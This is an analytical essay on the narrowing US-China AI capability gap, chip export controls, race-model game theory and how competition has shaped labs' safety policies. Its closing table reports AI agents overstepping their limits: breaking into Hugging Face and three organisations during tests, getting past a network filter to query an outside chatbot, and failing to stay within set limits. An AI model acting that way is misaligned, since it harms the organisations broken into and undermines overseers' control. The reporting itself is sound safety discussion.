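Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely". Stanford put the American lead at 2.7 per cent in March, according to Business Today (2026). In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3 per cent on another test, LiveBench, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on LiveBench and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*.

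A difference in percentages says little without knowing how hard the questions are. CAISI deals with this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each task. The chance of success depends on the first minus the second:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI measures ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task are about 14 times as good. If V4 Pro solves an easy task 95 per cent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 99.6 per cent of the time, and if V4 Pro solves a harder one half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93 per cent of the time. The same difference in ability can therefore produce a gap of 5 percentage points on one test and 43 on another.

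CAISI's results follow this pattern. On three sets of competition mathematics, V4 Pro came within 3 points of GPT-5.5. But on PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 per cent. On abstract puzzles that were mostly secret, V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 per cent.

Developers may also train for tests they know, or report only the tests on which they do well. DeepSeek's own results make V4 Pro look about two months behind, while CAISI estimates eight months. CAISI's estimate is more trustworthy because it chose its tests before it saw any results, though CAISI is part of the US government, which also has an interest in finding that American models lead.

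The largest gaps tend to appear on tests with long tasks. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a simulated attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The assessment also tested whether models could exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. The best American models gained full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. Extra compute may help most with this kind of work, although the tests can't separate the effect of compute from that of other advantages.

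### Why Chinese models are closer than the ratio implies

Better tests lengthen the measured lag to perhaps six to eight months, still less than half of 17 months. The lag is this short partly because a follower can skip experiments. OpenAI explained little about how it had trained its first reasoning models, but their release in September 2024 showed DeepSeek that the approach worked. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, which scores higher on Epoch AI's index than o1-mini, one of those first models.

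Suppose a leader spends 100 units of compute on a new model, 60 of them on experiments, and a follower can skip three quarters of the experiments. The follower needs only 55 units, so a compute ratio of 10 acts like a ratio of 5.5, and the implied lag falls from 17 months to about 13.

Distillation saves compute in another way, by letting a developer train on a stronger model's answers instead of discovering good answers through trial and error, which takes so much compute in post-training. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million exchanges linked to suspected distillation and blamed Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and others, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The FBI and two other American security agencies made similar accusations that month.

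The number of exchanges doesn't measure how much the models gained. Anthropic also wants tighter export controls, and Moonshot says Kimi K3 improved because of original changes to its design. The effects of American companies making distillation harder are better evidence. An unnamed source told Reuters that Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 partly because distillation had become harder. The Hong Kong outlet etnet, which carried more of the same report, says Moonshot had begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder to use. If this is right, distillation was saving Chinese developers a good deal of time.

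Engineering also reduces the compute a model needs. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters, the numbers that make up a model, but uses only 22 billion of them for each token. Training it therefore takes about a tenth of the arithmetic it would take if every token used all the parameters. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about 4 × 10²⁴ operations and that Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 3 with nearly 90 times as many. The two models have almost the same score on the index.

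This comparison makes the Chinese advantage look larger than it is, because some American models are equally efficient. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took only slightly more compute than R1 and scores about the same. GPT-5 beat xAI's Grok 4 with roughly an eighth of the training compute, although Epoch AI calls the compute estimates for both models speculative. American developers can also copy whatever DeepSeek publishes. Efficiency keeps China close only while its developers are more efficient than American ones, and the evidence that they are is mixed.

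Chinese developers can also use more American chips than legal sales since 2023 suggest. They stockpiled chips before the export rules became stricter that October, as Phillips-Robins notes, and have smuggled and rented others since. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) cites a report in The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3. An estimate of the ratio that leaves out rented chips will therefore predict too long a lag. The old stockpile matters less each year because leading models need much more compute than they did in 2023.

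A national ratio can also differ from the ratio between two developers. Several American companies train leading models, and they use many of their chips to serve customers around the world. By Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-5, released in August 2025, used 4.4 times as much training compute as Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released seven weeks later. That ratio implies a lag of 11 months. Qwen3-Max scored about 5 points below GPT-5 on the index, which equals four months of progress. Adding the seven weeks between the releases puts it nearly six months behind. Both compute figures are speculative, but they suggest that unequal shares of national compute explain some of the difference and that copying or efficiency explains much of the rest.

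All this makes it hard to say how much a year of large sales would shorten the capability lag. If the capability lag stays at about two fifths of the compute lag (7 months compared with 17), cutting the compute lag by 8 months would cut the capability lag by about 3 months. Extra chips would do less if Chinese developers are mostly waiting for American models to copy. They would matter more if American companies manage to stop distillation, because Chinese developers would then have to find good answers for themselves.

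### What Chinese developers say limits them

DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and executives at Tencent have named chips as their main problem, and Phillips-Robins writes that Chinese developers say so consistently. According to a source who described Moonshot's internal plans to Reuters, the company rents compute to train its models and prefers providers abroad. It usually leaves six months between major releases but expects that to become 12 months or more if it loses all its foreign compute, in which case Kimi K4 might not appear until the middle of 2027. The source said that Chinese data centres couldn't make up the difference.

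Suppose each new Moonshot model matches an American model that is six months old. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, its lag grows from 6 months to 12 between releases and averages 9. If it releases one every 12 months, the lag grows from 6 months to 18 and averages 12. So if losing foreign compute slowed releases from every six months to every 12, the average lag would grow by three months, even if each new model were still only six months behind at release.

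The forecast comes from one unnamed person, and Moonshot has reasons to exaggerate the harm while Beijing bargains over the rule. To work around the problem, Moonshot has tried to rent more compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors for training.

Z.ai is trying to do more with a smaller model. GLM-5.5 was to have about 3 trillion parameters. While it was delayed, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion. Z.ai says it performs as well as models with 2 to 3 trillion, but no independent tester has confirmed this. Z.ai also said that GLM-5.2 was better at coding than Opus 4.7, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

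Chinese AI companies are short of staff as well as chips. According to Qian, DeepSeek had a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025, and leading Chinese companies pay about an eighth of what American ones do. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. More compute might make Chinese companies more attractive to such researchers, but it wouldn't close the pay gap.

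### The lag since 2022

There is no good measurement of the lag from before the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the first chip rule, and since then the lag has varied between 4 and 14 months.

The gap seems to have shrunk between 2025 and the middle of 2026. AISI found that open models released between January and September 2025 were 6 to 10 months behind on hacking tasks, compared with 4 to 7 months for the two it tested in 2026. CAISI's estimate of the general lag fell from eight months to six between April and June. But CAISI had dropped the abstract puzzles, on which DeepSeek did badly, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Progress in China was uneven. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI judged it the best Chinese model yet, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1.

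The shorter lag doesn't prove that the controls failed, because it might have shrunk even more without them. For example, if the lag fell from 12 months to 6 with the controls but would have fallen to 3 without them, the controls added three months. A growing lag wouldn't prove that they worked either, since American companies might have spent more or had better ideas.

The controls also took effect gradually. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until October 2023 and rent Blackwell chips abroad until November 2026, so China's lag between those dates reflects partial controls. Meanwhile, ChatGPT's success drew money into AI in both countries, reasoning models changed what developers needed compute for, and distillation became common.

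The delays this autumn are also hard to interpret. Tom's Hardware links GLM-5.5's delay to Z.ai's reduced access to chips, but the new rule on remote access took effect only on 19 November, when the model was already nearly due. Reuters' source blamed safeguards against distillation for the missed date and expected the remote-access rule to cause further delay. If Chinese models fall behind in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the safeguards or the rule mattered more, because both will have been in force.

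### Running more copies

If two countries had equally good models, the one with ten times the compute could run about ten times as many copies. Returns diminish much less when chips are used to run models than when they are used to train them, because twice as many chips can serve roughly twice as many users or run twice as many AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). Chip sales would therefore be more certain to narrow the gap in deployment than the gap in capability.

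The size of that gap also depends on how each country uses its chips and how much compute each task needs. Suppose the United States has nine times China's compute. If it uses 40 per cent of its compute to run models and China uses 60 per cent, the United States has six times as much compute for running models. If Chinese models also need half as much compute per task, the United States can run three times as many tasks.

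Prices are only a rough guide to compute per task. AISI's simulated attack cost about $85 per attempt with Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, but Anthropic may earn a larger profit on each token, and V4 Pro is a weaker model. Chinese developers are also in a price war, and Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence thinks their industry might make no profit until 2030. CAISI made a fairer comparison between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven tests, and its cost ranged from 53 per cent less to 41 per cent more, which suggests a modest advantage, if any.

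Chinese chips also lag less at serving users than at training. By Tom's Hardware's figures, Nvidia's Rubin chip does about 25 times as much 4-bit arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950DT but has only about five times its memory bandwidth. Even if Beijing allowed H200s only for training, they would help with deployment, because companies could move their Huawei chips from training to serving users.

Enough compute can partly make up for a weaker model by allowing more attempts. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one attempt out of ten, while the best American models managed six or seven. If each attempt has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 65 per cent of the time needs only three. This would work less well against a real network, because failed attempts can alert defenders, which AISI's simulation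 lacked. It works better for problems where failed attempts do no harm and a correct answer is easy to check, such as many kinds of programming.

### If AI does the research

Anthropic expects compute to matter more as AI takes over research, because a developer could then use chips to run AI researchers as well as experiments. At present, a country with few chips can still have as many good researchers as its rival.

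Suppose research output is the square root of the number of researchers times the amount of compute, so that the two count equally. If two countries have the same number of human researchers, the one with ten times the compute produces about 3.2 times as much research. If AI systems do all the work and their number grows in proportion to compute, that country produces ten times as much. The equal weighting is only an assumption, but replacing human researchers with AI systems in this way widens the lead under any weighting in which researchers matter.

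A follower can still copy the results, but this may become harder. A company can use its best model for its own research for months before giving outsiders access, and Chinese developers can't distil the model until they have that access. AI researchers will also help less if the main limit is how long experiments take, because adding researchers doesn't shorten a six-week training run.

If the argument that better models speed up AI research is right, chip sales would become more valuable to China. DeepSeek has few employees compared with Anthropic, and AI models that do research could ease a staff shortage that money has not fixed, provided DeepSeek had the chips to run them. So far the evidence for a large effect is weak. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, but it would be expected to rise faster and faster if better models were greatly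 speeding up research. The effect might be real but hidden if further progress is also getting harder, or if the index poorly measures the skills that research needs.

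## Race models and the size of a lead

Anthropic argues that American developers will take more care if their Chinese rivals are further behind. Researchers have examined that idea with race models, games in which developers trade safety against speed to finish first. The models show what someone has to assume to conclude that a longer lead makes AI safer, and some plausible assumptions lead to the opposite conclusion. They can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is, because researchers choose the numbers that go into them.

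### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety level, wins. The probability that the winner's AI works as intended equals its safety level. If it doesn't, it causes a disaster that harms every team equally.

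A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the team's enmity towards that rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard has two options:

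- It can stay behind, which is worth s × (1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s.
- It can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is worth almost s − Δ.

Overtaking is better if s − Δ > s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses the highest safety level that still leaves the laggard with no reason to overtake:

leader's safety = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

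Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. If e is 0.5 and the lead, Δ, is 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. The laggard could win by cutting its safety to 0.2, but staying behind is also worth 0.2 to it (0.4 × 0.5). If the lead halves to 0.1, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent.

| Lead (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.25 | If e = 0.5 | If e = 1 |
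|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Once Δ is as large as e, the leader takes every precaution and a longer lead adds nothing.

It is hard to know where that point is, because Δ isn't measured in months. A lead of 1 equals the advantage a team would gain by dropping every precaution. Suppose dropping them would save a developer 12 months. China's lag of about seven months would then mean a Δ of 0.58, and if large chip sales cut the lag to four months, Δ would fall to 0.33. With enmity of 0.5, the chance of disaster would rise from zero to 33 per cent, and with enmity of 1 it would rise from 42 to 67 per cent. But if the lead started at 15 months, losing three of them would make no difference. The 12-month figure is invented, and these results depend heavily on it.

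### More teams and better information

The number of teams also matters, as does what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
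| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help it win. Once everyone's capability is known, two closely matched teams can see that a small cut in safety would decide the race. But if enmity and μ are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. And if teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

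American companies hide part of their lead when they test new AI models in private, and in this race model that secrecy usually lowers the risk. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that racing is likely to encourage secrecy, which makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers.

Open chip sales could add capable teams, such as Chinese start-ups that can't get enough chips today. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that more competitors can mean more danger. It models firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed and less into safety. Selling chips to China while factories are at full capacity would be similar, since more developers would share the same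 chips. If the supply of chips can grow, each firm has more resources, which can raise or lower the risk depending on the number of firms.

### How trade might change enmity

Chip sales may shrink the lead, Δ, but trade might also reduce enmity, e. Because the leader's safety is Δ/e, sales make the race safer only if they reduce enmity by a larger percentage than they reduce the lead. Suppose Δ is 0.2 and e is 0.5. If sales cut Δ by a quarter, to 0.15, e would have to fall below 0.375 for the leader to become more careful. Likewise, a ban that lengthens the lead by a quarter makes the leader less careful if it raises enmity by more than a quarter.

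The formula uses the laggard's enmity because the laggard decides whether overtaking is worth the risk. Beijing's fear of a safe American win therefore matters more than Washington's fear of a Chinese one. Chip controls probably increase Beijing's fear, but Americans' stated reasons for wanting the lead may increase it more. Katzke and Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that Amodei has called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which gives China reason to worry about its security.

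Buying Nvidia chips probably wouldn't make Beijing much less worried about American superintelligence. Nobody has measured the effect, and the two countries traded freely in AI chips until 2022 but remained rivals. Armstrong and colleagues discuss more ambitious measures, such as joint projects and agreement on common aims. They also mention sharing technology, and *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one dangerous kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. A chip deal could take that form, but the January 2026 rule doesn't require China to stop developing any kind of AI.

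### When luck can decide the race

In the model above, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. A state's chance of winning is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

Here d is the state's score minus its rival's, exp(x) means 2.718 to the power x, and m is the decisiveness of the race. If d is 0.2, the leading state wins 55 per cent of the time when m is 1 and 98 per cent when m is 20.

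As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches the smaller of 1 and Δ/e, as in the earlier formula. Cutting corners hardly improves a state's chances when m is close to zero, so both states take every precaution whatever the gap. The size of the lead therefore matters most to people who think a small advantage will settle the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that states are more likely to believe this when they expect rapid progress, as Amodei does.

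They also qualify the earlier result about information. States that know each other's capability may learn that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut corners. In this model, openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when the race is highly decisive. In one example, openness becomes the more dangerous of the two at an m of about 6.

False beliefs about the gap can also start a race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and American officials thought the United States was far behind. But by 1961 the United States had built 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues use the case to illustrate their model, not to test it. The case is still a useful warning for chip policy, since American estimates of Huawei's output for a single year have differed by a factor of four.

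### A laggard that gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can be safer than an uneven one. In its model, two states learn about a technology over time. At any point, each can deploy its most powerful version, deploy a weaker one that it understands better, or wait. In one example, a laggard that deploys the best version it can build has an 11 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up with the leader first, it can deploy an equally powerful version with a 1 per cent chance of disaster.

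The laggard's choice depends on enmity and on how good its technology is. If its technology is poor, a gamble would probably fail, so it waits. If its technology is fairly good and enmity is high, it gambles because it expects to lose otherwise. In that case, letting it catch up would reduce the risk. If enmity is moderate, the laggard gambles only once it has caught up, so a close race is more dangerous, as in the earlier model.

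The two models reach different results because they give the laggard different options. When Armstrong's two teams know each other's capability, the leader cuts its own safety precautions just enough to stop the laggard from overtaking, so the laggard never wins. In Stafford's model, the laggard can deploy its technology at any time, and it may win or cause a disaster before the leader acts.

China's best models are only about seven months behind, so it looks more like a capable laggard than a hopeless one. If Beijing's enmity is high, the present gap could be more dangerous than either a much smaller or a much larger one. Either selling China many chips or withholding far more than the United States does now could then reduce the danger, so this result gives policymakers little help in choosing between them. Stafford and colleagues warn against general conclusions about widening or narrowing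 the gap. Lower enmity is the only change that never increases risk in their model.

They also find that safety research can make states bolder. In an example with fairly low enmity, both states hold back their most powerful versions while one state leads, as long as deploying those versions carries more than about a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If research cuts that risk below about 17 per cent, both deploy them at every stage of the race, and the total risk can be higher than before the research. Once states are deploying those versions, further improvements make the race safer. If this is right, some of the safety that a leader gains by using its lead for research could disappear when it or its rival deploys something more powerful.

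Some experimental evidence suggests that people who fall behind take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had pairs of people choose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward 1 step. An unsafe choice moved them forward 1.5 steps but raised their chance of a setback if they won or tied. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. In data from 338 participants, people tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind and after their opponent had chosen it.

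This evidence is weak. The researchers had planned to test whether people would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, and whether a person's attitude to risk predicted their choices. The data supported neither idea, and they found the effect of falling behind in later, exploratory analysis. The effect of a player's position was statistically significant in one version of that analysis (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). An unsafe choice also endangered only the player who made it, whereas a disaster in the other models harms everyone.

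### Developers who get caught

Han and others have also built evolutionary models, in which more successful strategies become more common over time. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a safe developer pays for precautions and moves more slowly than an unsafe one, which itself bears the risk of disaster. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that the public finds out about unsafe development, in which case nobody buys the product.

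If an unsafe developer works 1.5 times as fast as a safe rival, and the two share the market in proportion to their speed, the unsafe developer gets 60 per cent of the market instead of 50. If it has more than a one in six chance of being caught and losing everything, its expected share falls below 50 per cent. This calculation leaves out the cost of precautions and the prize for winning the whole race, both of which would strengthen the incentive to skip precautions.

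If that is roughly how the market works, inspections and incident reports can make developers careful even when a rival is close. They would do little to restrain a government that wants AI for its armed forces, because such a government has no customers to lose.

### Pausing or racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between two options. Each of two states can race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) or pause to make it safe. The chance of catastrophe is 15 per cent if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that pauses is less likely to win but still can.

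The result depends on C, the harm from a catastrophe compared with the benefit of a safe win. The table uses their formulas for a race in which the winner takes everything and luck has only a small effect.

| Cost of catastrophe (C) | States level | One state ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race (15% risk) | Both race (15% risk) |
| 2.5 | Both race (15%) or both pause (0%) | Leader pauses, laggard races (6% risk) |
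| 5 | Both race (15%) or both pause (0%) | Both pause (0%) |

When two outcomes are possible, each state wants to do whatever it expects the other to do. In the middle row, a lead prevents both the worst outcome, in which both states race, and the best, in which both pause. The leader has room to be careful, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it. In the bottom row, the lead has no downside, because the leader will pause whatever the laggard does, and the laggard then prefers to pause too.

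The older model already allows the loss from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe win, which Roussel and colleagues present as an advance in their own model. When the winner takes everything, a loss of C times that value is equivalent to an enmity of 1 / (1 + C), so a C of 1 is an enmity of 0.5 and a C of 4 is an enmity of 0.2. Enmity in this sense can therefore fall without any improvement in relations if both governments come to fear a disaster more.

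The paper is a preprint, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper cites open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes as signs that governments fear a disaster more than they used to. Most of that evidence comes from the United States and Europe, and little of it bears on Beijing, whose choice as the laggard matters most in the table.

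### How realistic the assumptions are

**A single winner.** In most of these models the race ends when one side succeeds. Emery-Xu and colleagues instead let the loser's precautions affect the risk as well, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because it bears all the delay from its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. Safety falls to 55 per cent of its earlier level when neither side knows its capability, enmity is 0.9 and both contribute equally to the risk, unless both were already taking every precaution.

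There may also be no finish line. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth running. Chinese developers have usually matched American models within months, which supports the idea that being first brings only a temporary advantage. If that continues, neither side loses much by coming second, so enmity in these models' sense is low and the size of the lead matters less. But if AI begins to improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months could matter a great deal.

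**One team for each country.** The leader's safety depends on its nearest rival, which for a leading American company is often another American company. When rivals differ in enmity, the leader's safety is limited by the rival with the lowest Δ/e, the leader's lead over that rival divided by the enmity between them. Suppose an American rival is 0.1 behind with enmity of 0.2, which limits the leader's safety to 0.5, and a Chinese rival is 0.6 behind with enmity of 1, which would allow safety of 0.6. A longer lead over China would not raise the leader's safety, because the American rival would still limit it to 0.5. But if chip sales cut the Chinese lag to 0.3, the leader's safety would fall to 0.3.

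This weakens the safety argument for withholding chips, unless the US government also limits competition at home. A law that made every American company test its models for longer would reduce the competitive pressure on them, and the lead over China would then determine how long the country could delay without falling behind. Governments aren't single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president also has elections to win, and so may favour quick results over a policy better for the country in the long run.

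Armstrong's model assumes that a disaster harms everyone, but some accidents would mainly hurt the country that caused them. If a disaster caused by the leader left the laggard as well off as a safe win by the leader would, the laggard would have less reason to prevent the leader from winning. With e at 0.5 and Δ at 0.2, the leader could then choose safety of 0.7 instead of 0.4, which would cut its chance of disaster from 60 to 30 per cent. The race to the bottom is therefore worst for dangers that cross borders, such as an AI system that escapes human control.

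In Armstrong's model, the leader knows exactly how dangerous its AI is, so it uses its lead to take as much care as it can without losing. A real developer may think the danger is small, or prefer to use its lead to get further ahead. If so, withholding chips from China would lengthen the lead without making anyone more careful.

A lead's effect on safety also depends on how the country gets it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that safety researchers use current AI systems. If capabilities improve twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation, so they have made less progress by the time any given level of capability arrives. The United States avoids this loss if it gains its lead by slowing Chinese developers rather than by speeding up its own. This favours export controls over subsidies for American AI, provided American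 companies don't respond to the controls by speeding up.

### Whether a large lead invites attack

A very large lead could also be dangerous because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage may use sabotage or force to stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, made this argument well known. Katzke and Futerman had set out a version of it a few months earlier.

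Katzke and Futerman start from the beliefs of people who want the United States to race. If superintelligence would let its owner defeat any other country, it would presumably also let its owner destroy or disable a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could retaliate. China and Russia would then have reason to attack American data centres or chip factories while they still could. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. In their view, the United States could avoid a significant risk of such an attack only if one of three things were true:

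- Its nuclear-armed rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then the United States wouldn't need to race them.
- It could hide how close it was. They think this is unlikely, because such a project would use a lot of power, chips and people.
- China thought it had a good enough chance of winning. That would take a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The last condition weakens the safety argument for a long lead. In Armstrong's model a lead gives the leader time to be careful, but here it takes away the laggard's hope of winning, which gives the laggard a reason to attack. Chip sales would restore some of that hope by narrowing the lead.

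The argument only works if superintelligence arrives suddenly and gives a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept that if progress is gradual, other states can probably keep up and therefore have less to fear. Experts are also still debating whether AGI would fundamentally change the nuclear balance, according to Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025).

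An attack on American data centres would also risk nuclear war, which is at least as bad for the attacker as losing the race. Katzke and Futerman reply that a government might take that risk if it thought the alternative was permanent defeat. The historical evidence only partly supports them. A study that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite found that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but those involving nuclear build-ups were not.

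China can also copy American AI, which is safer than attacking. Katzke and Futerman say that China can keep up with an American project if spying works, but may otherwise turn to force. So far Chinese developers have kept fairly close with the help of distillation and smuggled or rented chips. That makes an attack less likely for now, although closing any of those routes would make copying harder and force relatively more attractive.

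Game theorists disagree about whether the two countries could agree to hold back. Katzke and Futerman think the situation is a trust dilemma, in which each state would hold back if it expected the other to. Their payoff table seems to have two numbers swapped, because as printed a state does better to hold back even when its rival races. With that corrected, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will too, though this encouragingly low threshold depends on invented payoffs.

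*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma. The United States and China both choose sabotage because each does better that way whatever the other does, even though cooperation would give them the fastest economic growth. The possibility of pre-emptive strikes makes the situation even less stable. Cooperation becomes possible once Root adds dangers that grow over time and threaten both countries, such as AI that doesn't do what its makers intended.

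Chip sales would probably have little effect on the danger of an attack unless they changed the lead a lot. If a year of large sales shortened China's lag by about three months, that might hardly change Beijing's view of whether it was heading for permanent defeat. Sales could matter more for Taiwan, where *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that racing could lead to war. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips there, so if China could buy them, fighting that stopped the factories would cut off an important supply. That might make Beijing a little more cautious, but it has wanted control of Taiwan since long before AI chips existed.

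## What competition has done to safety work in practice

American developers have cut back safety work because of competition, or reserved the right to, but the rivals that worried them seem mostly to have been American too. China comes up more in Washington, where politicians use it as a reason not to regulate. Competition doesn't always lead developers to put safety second. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training for safety reasons, even though neither had a clear lead over the other.

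### Shorter tests and conditional promises

In January 2025, a week after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, responded that his company would "pull up some releases". He didn't say that OpenAI would test less, though, and a company can bring a release forward without skipping tests.

In April 2025, the Financial Times' *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* reported that some testers had less than a week to examine OpenAI's o3 model, whereas testers of GPT-4 had six months. The newspaper attributed this to competition with companies such as Meta, Google and xAI, all of them American. OpenAI replied that it had automated more of its tests, so the shorter time may overstate how much care was lost. But a tester of GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only after two months.

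Developers have also changed their safety policies to take account of competition. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since 24 February 2026, drops that promise. If Anthropic lacked a significant lead over a competitor, it would no longer pause, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense for Anthropic to make commitments alone while competitors pressed ahead.

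OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it updated its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only after confirming that the risks had changed and publicly disclosing what it was doing. OpenAI has since said that it will rewrite its safety rules, so it may change or drop this exception. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that it might follow its framework only if other developers adopted similar measures.

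None of these conditions singles out China. Anthropic's makes caution depend on the size of a lead, much as the race models do. In early September 2026 Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's best model and OpenAI's the same score, so Anthropic had no significant lead, however far behind the Chinese models were. Keeping chips from China wouldn't have given it one, although Anthropic's condition appears to support withholding them.

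Companies choose which reasons to give, and a promise that has become hard to keep is easier to drop if they can blame competitors. Nobody can observe what Anthropic would have done without competitors. American executives may also worry about China more than their companies' policies suggest. Anthropic has said that a close Chinese rival puts companies under pressure to skip tests, but it said so in an essay that argues for tighter chip controls.

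### Pauses during the race

If racing simply prevented caution, the decisions in this table wouldn't have happened.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it stopped | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July |
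| August | Anthropic | External tests of hacking ability, and some riskier training for several weeks | Claude models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests |
| September | OpenAI | All other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | An agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| September | OpenAI | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model hadn't reliably stayed within the limits set for it |

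OpenAI described its August decisions in *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic described its own in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Press Trust of India reported the September pause in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), and Reuters reported the shelved release in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The reason for the September pause is in some doubt, as the Associated Press tied it to earlier incidents in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

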